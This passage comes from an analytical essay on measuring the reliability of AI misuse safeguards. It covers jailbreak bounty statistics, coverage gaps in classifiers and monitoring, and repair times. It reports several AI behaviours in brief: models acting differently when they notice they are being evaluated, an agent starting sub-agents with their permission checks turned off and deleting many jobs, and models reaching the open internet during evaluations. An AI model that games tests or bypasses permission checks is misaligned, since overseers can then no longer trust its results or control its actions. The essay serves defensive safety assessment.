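Lohn's method gives 0.95¹⁹, or 0.38. Over 15 defences the difference grows to a factor of 100. Each attacker has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of success, and the chance that at least one of the 100,000 succeeds is about 99%. It would take seven more defences, 22 in total, to bring that chance below 5%. Lohn's general conclusion therefore still holds, but an average is again a poor guide to the most successful attacker.

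### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose testers make *n* attempts and none succeeds. If the true failure probability is q, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and supporting the 0.00005 claimed for the three barriers together would take about 60,000. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

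Software engineers worked through the consequences of this in the early 1990s, when aircraft makers were starting to rely on computers for flight control. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. That is roughly 114,000 years, so nobody can test such a system long enough to confirm that it meets the requirement. Running several versions of the software side by side doesn't solve the problem, because confirming that they fail independently would take just as much testing.

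Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone with no strong initial opinion about a system, after seeing it run for a time without failing, should give it only about even odds of running for as long again. By the same reasoning, after 300 clean trials the chance of another 300 clean ones is about one half, and the chance of getting through a year with 1,000 harmful attempts without a failure is about 23%. Anyone much more confident than this must have other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works. An engineer can often get such evidence for a permission check by reading the code, but not for a refusal.

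AI developers can run trials more cheaply than aircraft makers can, so 60,000 trials are feasible, and the bounty testers described below ran more than that. But the bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the attempts that the system will face after release.

The independence assumption is easy to violate. If 300 trials consist of ten variations on each of 30 ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the developer effectively has 30 trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%.

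### Who chooses the trials

When a test resembles real use, the measured rate can predict the real one quite well. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model regenerate the final answer, and counted the answers that broke OpenAI's content policies. To check the method, OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.5 and compared the results with the rates seen in the product. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, though it was larger for rare violations. That is very accurate for a rate like 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns.

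The method works because most people next month will behave much like people did last month, but last month's conversations don't include an attacker with a new technique.

An experiment by Timm and colleagues shows how much depends on who picks the attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations of known jailbreak techniques at random, then had one experienced tester choose 500 combinations of the same techniques.

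| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the success rate of random combinations against Gemini is 1.1% to 2.8%. That is a sound estimate for random combinations, but the expert's success rate was 25 times higher. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to a particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

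For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert's 500 failures give an upper bound of about 0.6% on the success rate, but only for combinations like those the expert chose, none of which were adaptive attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful goals and found that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes, while fixed disguises almost never worked.

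### Bounties on newer classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic had bounty participants attack four generations of classifier guards. Participants again had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that drew answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak had to draw answers to all eight at that level of detail.

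| Guard | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One check on request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheap check first, better check if suspicious | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

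The last row's 0.005 per thousand is the rate at which attempts led to the discovery of a new method. Someone who has the method can get answers to most of the questions without discovering it again, so it would be a serious mistake to treat the figure as a failure probability of 1 in 200,000.

The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort. Participants averaged 114 attempts an hour over an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, so much of the work was probably automated. A participant who used a script to send another 200,000 hopeless prompts would halve the measured rate without making the guard any stronger.

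The improvement from the oldest guard to the newest is less certain than it appears in the table. At the oldest guard's rate, participants would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and payments also changed between rounds. The newer guards have other clear advantages, though, since the production version adds far less computation than the oldest guard and blocks only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

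Hours of skilled work are a more useful measure for a safety case. If participants find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak imply that finding one takes at least 580 hours on average, at 95% confidence. If 100 equally skilled people each spent 50 hours on the production version, they could still find up to nine on average. This is much less reassuring than the 1 in 200,000 figure from the same test.

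The measured failure rate also applies only to people like the bounty's participants. They made more than half a million attempts against the guard that starts with a low-compute check, and none found a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort, so the bounty result was not an upper bound on what those experts could do.

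### What government testers achieved

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the best available stand-in for a highly skilled attacker. Its results for OpenAI's models show that a good score on test prompts can be a poor predictor of how well a model resists such testers.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe responses to 99.8% of one set of synthetic cybersecurity prompts, according to OpenAI. The monitoring system around the model caught 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content in a separate, deliberately difficult test. Multiplying the two failure rates, 0.002 and 0.194, gives a joint failure probability of about 4 in 10,000. Yet AISI developed universal jailbreaks, often within hours, that worked on long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

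OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of GPU time. The best one it found let an attacker complete 10% of test tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. That 0% applies to one known attack, and AISI expects further testing to turn up more jailbreaks like those it reported.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that earlier in 2026 AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a version that customers never used, and a safety case that cited the updates would have had no independent measurement of their effect.

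*State of Jailbreaks* reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

For GPT-5.6, AISI's testers could again read the monitoring model's reasoning. They also had the exact wording of its policy and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. Real attackers would probably take longer, but nobody has published a comparison showing how much longer.

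### Errors in the measurement itself

Most large tests use AI models to decide whether an answer was harmful, and these graders make mistakes. Timm and colleagues compared their grader with human labels on 600 responses. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, and it missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% in biology.

If those error rates carry over to another test, a tester can correct for them:

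true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

Here f is the share of failed attacks that the grader counts as successes (false alarms), and m is the share of successes that it misses. Correcting for both errors raises a measured rate of 20% to 24% but lowers a measured rate of 5% to 3.6%, because false alarms make up a larger share of a low measured rate. A measured rate of 2% could consist entirely of false alarms. For a strong safeguard, people therefore need to check every apparent success and a sample of the apparent failures.

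Missed successes also weaken the evidence from a test that records none. If the grader misses a third of real successes, 300 trials with no recorded success give an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate instead of 1%.

The grader's missed successes have a larger effect when a test sets a threshold. If the grader misses successes at its average rate, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to be scored at the 75% that Timm and colleagues require of a universal jailbreak. Their counts are therefore probably too low and may omit some attacks that work nine times out of ten.

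A measured failure rate can also be wrong because the model recognises the test. Suppose a model recognises half of the test prompts as tests and refuses all of those, but complies with 10% of the rest. The test will show a failure rate of 5%, but the model will comply with 10% of real attackers' prompts. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none, but in a few cases a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in its own tests of whether GPT-6 Astra behaves as intended doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

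This is mainly a problem for refusals. A classifier guard that only scores text is less likely to reason about whether someone is testing it, though it may still do unusually well on attacks that resemble its training data. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations should help with ordinary requests, because those prompts come from real use.

### When a red team's result is an upper bound

A developer can reply that it doesn't need to predict exactly what attackers will achieve. If its red team is more skilled, better paid and better informed than any likely attacker, the team's success rate is a conservative estimate of the attacker's. Clymer and colleagues make this assumption for novices.

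There are good reasons to think that paid testers find more failures than a novice attacker would. At the time of its May 2025 report, Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or up to $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours. Few novices could match the people this attracts. OpenAI's testers also saw information about its safeguards that an outsider would have to guess.

As with the effort estimates, the weakness is that a rare outsider may be better than the red team and may share a method. We know such people exist because experts beat Anthropic's guard after the bounty participants had failed.

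A good track record would be the most persuasive evidence. Before each release, the developer could publish how long it expects outsiders to take to find a universal jailbreak, then record the jailbreaks people find. If outsiders took longer than forecast over several releases, that would support the claim that the red team is stronger. A single jailbreak found much sooner than forecast would count heavily against it. AISI recommends continuing to measure risk after release, such as through repeated testing or a bounty, which could supply the data.

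A developer could also hire two teams that don't communicate and compare what they find. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses and the other finds eight. If six are the same, a standard estimate puts the total at 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13, and the teams have found most of them. If only one is the same, the estimate is 80 and most remain undiscovered. Even this is probably too low, since both teams will tend to miss the weaknesses that are hard to find.

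The developer should also measure how much the testers' extra information helps them, for example by giving some teams full access and others only what a customer sees. If full access made testers ten times faster, their results would leave a wide margin for more skilled attackers. If it made little difference, the margin would depend entirely on the testers' skill.

The sample size for such a bound is the number of testers. Suppose 40 testers, each at least as capable as a real attacker, work on the complete system for as long as an attacker would, and none gets all the answers a harmful project needs. The 95% upper bound on an attacker's chance of success is then about 7%, regardless of how many prompts the testers sent. To lower the bound to 1%, the developer would need about 300 such testers, all of whom failed.

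## Is the barrier present on every path, and repaired in time?

Even the best testers attack a product only through the access the developer gives them. Their results don't apply to someone who reaches the same model by a route where a safeguard is missing, because that person faces a different system.

A barrier's failure probability covers only the attempts that reach it. To get the figure a safety case needs, a developer has to include the rest:

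effective failure probability = (1 − c) + c × p

Here c is the share of harmful attempts that reach the barrier, and p is the probability that the barrier fails on one of those attempts. With p = 0.01 and c = 0.95, the share of harmful attempts that the barrier doesn't stop is 0.05 + 0.0095, or about 0.06. More than four-fifths of that comes from attempts that never reach the barrier.

| Share of harmful attempts covered | Failure probability on those | Effective failure probability | Risk reduction |
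|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.060 | 17-fold |
| 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 20-fold |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 50-fold |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.060 | 17-fold |

If a classifier covers 95% of harmful attempts, making it fail a tenth as often hardly helps, and even a perfect one can't reduce the risk more than 20-fold. A classifier that fails five times as often does just as well if it covers 99% of attempts.

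A route's share of harmful attempts can be very different from its share of traffic. Suppose 1% of a product's traffic takes a route with no classifier. If misuse is as common there as elsewhere, c is 0.99. If it is ten times as common, c falls to about 0.91 and the effective failure probability rises to 0.10. If attackers discover the route and all move to it, c is close to zero. A route that few people know about may instead attract less than its share of misuse, which would put c above 0.99.

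### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic disclosed a large gap of this kind in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. In May 2025 the company first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that until April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where paid workers talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, the vast majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

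The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing from this traffic reached a reviewer. Because this was a common-cause failure, an analyst who multiplied the failure probabilities of the blocking classifiers and the later review would have credited two barriers on a path that had neither. Any protection inside the conversation had to come from the model's own refusals, which Anthropic's February argument gave essentially no credit against a determined attacker.

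Screening the workers might have made up for some of this, but outside vendors did it. According to the August report, many of these vendors couldn't have stopped even someone seeking a known chemical or biological weapon, the less demanding of the two weapons threats Anthropic tracks. Anthropic also thinks such a person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of the vendors. That would have been good cover, because a red-teamer's job is to ask for harmful answers.

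#### What the review can show

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations from the affected period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from everyone else. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations containing information that could be put to both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

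This is fairly good evidence about the 62, but weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts, where Anthropic thinks an attacker could have been. If 30 of 378 transcripts are checked and all 30 are clean, up to 34 of the others could still contain misuse, at 95% confidence. The review's reliability also depends on how much misuse Sonnet 5 missed, particularly in questions that look harmless individually.

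Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But someone could have spread a long project over many short conversations, and the average worker had about 2,700 exchanges over the eleven months. A better reason to think the gap did little harm is probably that few of the 50,000 workers wanted a weapon, and those few would have had to notice that the classifiers were off.

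#### The changed rating

The gap was open in February, when Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" without considering its human feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company now rates the February risk as "low", a change that was not based on the classifiers' measured performance.

Because of the discovery, Anthropic also sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A quantitative safety case could quantify this likelihood. If a developer thinks there is an even chance that some undiscovered route carries 2% of harmful attempts, it should add 0.01 to the effective failure probability. For the classifier in the first row of the table, that would be as much as its own mistakes contribute.

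The gap closed in April 2026, and Anthropic says it published the details partly so that other developers would check for the same problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was more troubled by how long such mistakes last than by their occurrence. If thezvi heard that someone had got past the classifiers, thezvi would now think there was a good chance that the person had avoided them entirely, without needing a jailbreak.

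### Exemptions and the people who hold them

Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. A vaccine researcher may need answers that a classifier would block, and Anthropic has exempted some users from its blocking classifiers since it introduced them. In the October 2024 plan on its policy page, Anthropic called vetting a "compensating control" for such cases and said it would judge partners on their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their intended use was. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists manual vetting of exempted users among the company's protections.

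On an exempted account, the classifier's failure probability is 1. Vetting reduces the number of people who would try to misuse the account, which is a separate term in the calculation. If one in 10,000 people who get access intends serious harm, a group of 50,000 poorly screened contractors would include five such people on average. A group of 500 exempted researchers would include 0.05, or 0.005 if vetting catches nine in ten. A small, well-vetted group can therefore add very little risk, and developers can say so openly in a safety case as long as they count the group separately.

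Vetting covers the account holder, but someone else may use the account. A thief might steal the login, or an outsider might plant instructions in a document that an exempted customer's agent reads. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's argument that planted instructions are extremely unlikely to yield serious help with a biological weapon. The company reasons that if hijacking agents at scale worked, criminals would already be doing it to get free computing for ordinary tasks, and nobody knows of a large operation of that sort. This argument is sensible for hijacking at scale, but less reassuring about an attacker who needs only one exempted agent and has picked out its owner in advance.

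#### Monitoring after the event

On an exempted path, the main remaining check on what people ask is monitoring after the conversation. Anthropic had already reduced the role of this monitoring by February 2026, so the exemptions depended more on vetting.

A newer method, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), may restore some of that protection. After responding, Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation and gives it a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It has been in use since June, and Zhang and colleagues say it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

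The 94% measures agreement with another AI system, so misuse that both systems miss doesn't lower it. The assessment also comes from the model that had the conversation, and someone who talked that model into helping may also have convinced it that the request was harmless. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a million conversations with 100 high-priority cases would give reviewers about 10,000 flags, of which 94 would be real, so they would rely heavily on the priority scores.

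Monitoring also has coverage gaps. Some customers have arrangements under which Anthropic doesn't keep their data, so nobody can review their conversations later. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. It says it caught several attacks on customers' own systems only by looking across many requests.

### Repair as part of the credit

Once an attacker has a jailbreak that works, the barrier is effectively missing for that attacker until the developer fixes it. For jailbreaks that don't overlap, the share of time a barrier is down is roughly:

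share of time down = (time to notice + time to fix) / average time between new jailbreaks

Suppose a new public jailbreak appears every 60 days, and the developer takes four days to notice it and two to fix it. The barrier is down 10% of the time. If harmful attempts arrive evenly over time, a classifier with 95% coverage and a failure probability of 0.01 has an effective failure probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.15. The real figure would probably be higher, because a public jailbreak attracts people who want to use it.

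The time a developer takes to notice a problem can matter far more than the time it takes to fix it, though developers tend to emphasise the fix. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. For about two weeks the key had given access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, less than 1% of the time the model had been exposed.

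#### How a developer finds out

Anthropic pays a bounty for universal jailbreaks so that it learns of them earlier. It has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Prize money and participation measure effort, but a safety case needs an estimate of the share of jailbreaks in use that the bounty finds. thezvi reads the August report as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. A developer that loses access to testers like these should expect to take longer to notice jailbreaks, however generous its bounty.

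Threat intelligence traces misuse back to the people responsible. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported cases from December 2025 to August 2026. According to the Associated Press (2026), the company says it blocked all the malicious activity it identified, used the cases to strengthen its safeguards, and passed information to governments and other companies. This deserves some credit, because a banned attacker has to start again and other companies can watch for the same person once warned. But we can't calculate a repair rate from these cases, because nobody knows how much malicious activity the company failed to identify.

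Anthropic's 2024 plan for responding to a jailbreak was to retrain the classifiers on it and test them before deploying them. If that took too long, the company could change the model's instructions to reinforce its limits in the meantime, and difficult cases would go to human reviewers. New instructions are quick to introduce, but they work only if the model follows them, so a safety case should give them much less credit than a tested repair.

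### Withdrawing a model: Claude Fable 5

A company can also withdraw the model. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026 and later restored it for all users worldwide. While a model is suspended, no jailbreak works on it through the company's own service, so suspension is about as close to a deterministic control as a response can get. But every legitimate customer loses access too, so a developer that wants credit for its willingness to suspend a model should set out in advance what evidence would trigger a suspension and how long the decision would take.

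Coverage is especially important for Fable 5 because it has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. Fable 5 differs in having broader blocking classifiers, so a route that skipped them would in effect give uninvited users access to Mythos 5. In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic concluded that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but that conclusion applies only to routes where the safeguards run.

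In a post after the redeployment, Anthropic said the cyber classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful work, such as ransomware, and also work that both professionals and criminals do, such as developing exploits, until it has better ways to limit that work to people it trusts. Anthropic made the safety margin wider than on earlier models, so the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. The wider margin should lower p but has no effect on c, and it somewhat hinders people who defend computer systems.

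#### Grading a jailbreak

The same post proposes a draft scale for how serious a cyber jailbreak is. Reviewers score it on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
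- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically level 0. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it.

Capability gain, like uplift, depends on what else is available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have scored highly for capability gain then, but would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

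An agreed scale would help with comparisons between companies, but techniques with the same total can differ in how urgently they need fixing. A powerful technique known only to one trusted researcher could have the same total as a moderate one that is already circulating. The moderate one needs fixing first, though the powerful one could quickly become much more dangerous if it leaked. The scale also doesn't measure how long a technique worked or how many people used it, so a developer would need to record those separately to estimate harm.

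### Permission checks have gaps too

A deterministic control almost never fails on the attempts it checks, so nearly all of its effective failure probability comes from missing coverage. Suppose the permission check at the company whose AI agent handles email makes a mistake on one message in 10,000 but covers only 99% of the ways to send a file. Its effective failure probability is then 0.0101, close to the 0.01 in the running example. The missing 1% might be a calendar tool that can attach documents to invitations.

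An incident in Anthropic's August report shows how such a gap can arise. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the new agents, and staff found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from bypassing the permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees.

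Network isolation can fail in the same way. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four. A developer that counted each evaluation's isolation as an independent safeguard would have missed that connection.

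Engineers can easily test whether a safeguard is missing, even a learned one, because a classifier either runs on a given route or doesn't. Once an hour, a developer can send every route a harmless test phrase that the classifier always blocks, and raise an alarm if an answer comes back. This would have exposed the gap on the human feedback platforms on the first day, provided they were on the list of routes. Anthropic's February report left them out, so the list should come from records of where the models run, such as computing bills, and not from anyone's memory of the company's products.

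### Records that would settle the question

A coverage audit would start from that list and show, for each route, who can use it, which barriers are on, and when someone last checked. The developer could then sample conversations at random from its models' raw output and check whether each has a classifier result. If 3,000 conversations all have one, the developer can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of traffic is uncovered. The auditor should sample small routes separately, because a random sample of all traffic could easily miss them.

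The scope of an audit matters as much as its result. After Anthropic reported three incidents from a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, US Rep. Casar's office asked which models, period and types of evaluation the review had covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents. An AI safety case should answer the same questions about its classifiers before anyone asks.

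For each failure, the developer should record when it began, when someone noticed it, and when the repair took effect on every route. The API key incident went unnoticed for about two weeks and then took about 90 minutes to repair, while the human feedback gap went unnoticed for about eleven months. An average of the repair times alone would make both look excellent because it leaves out the time before anyone noticed, so the developer should also publish the longest exposure, measured from the start of a failure to its repair.

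Counts of incidents by route would help a developer estimate c from harmful attempts instead of traffic. If a route with 1% of traffic produced 10% of confirmed misuse, the developer should weight it at 10%. The developer should report these counts with a record of how closely it monitored each route. For eleven months, Anthropic's human feedback platforms would have shown no flagged conversations, because the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging.
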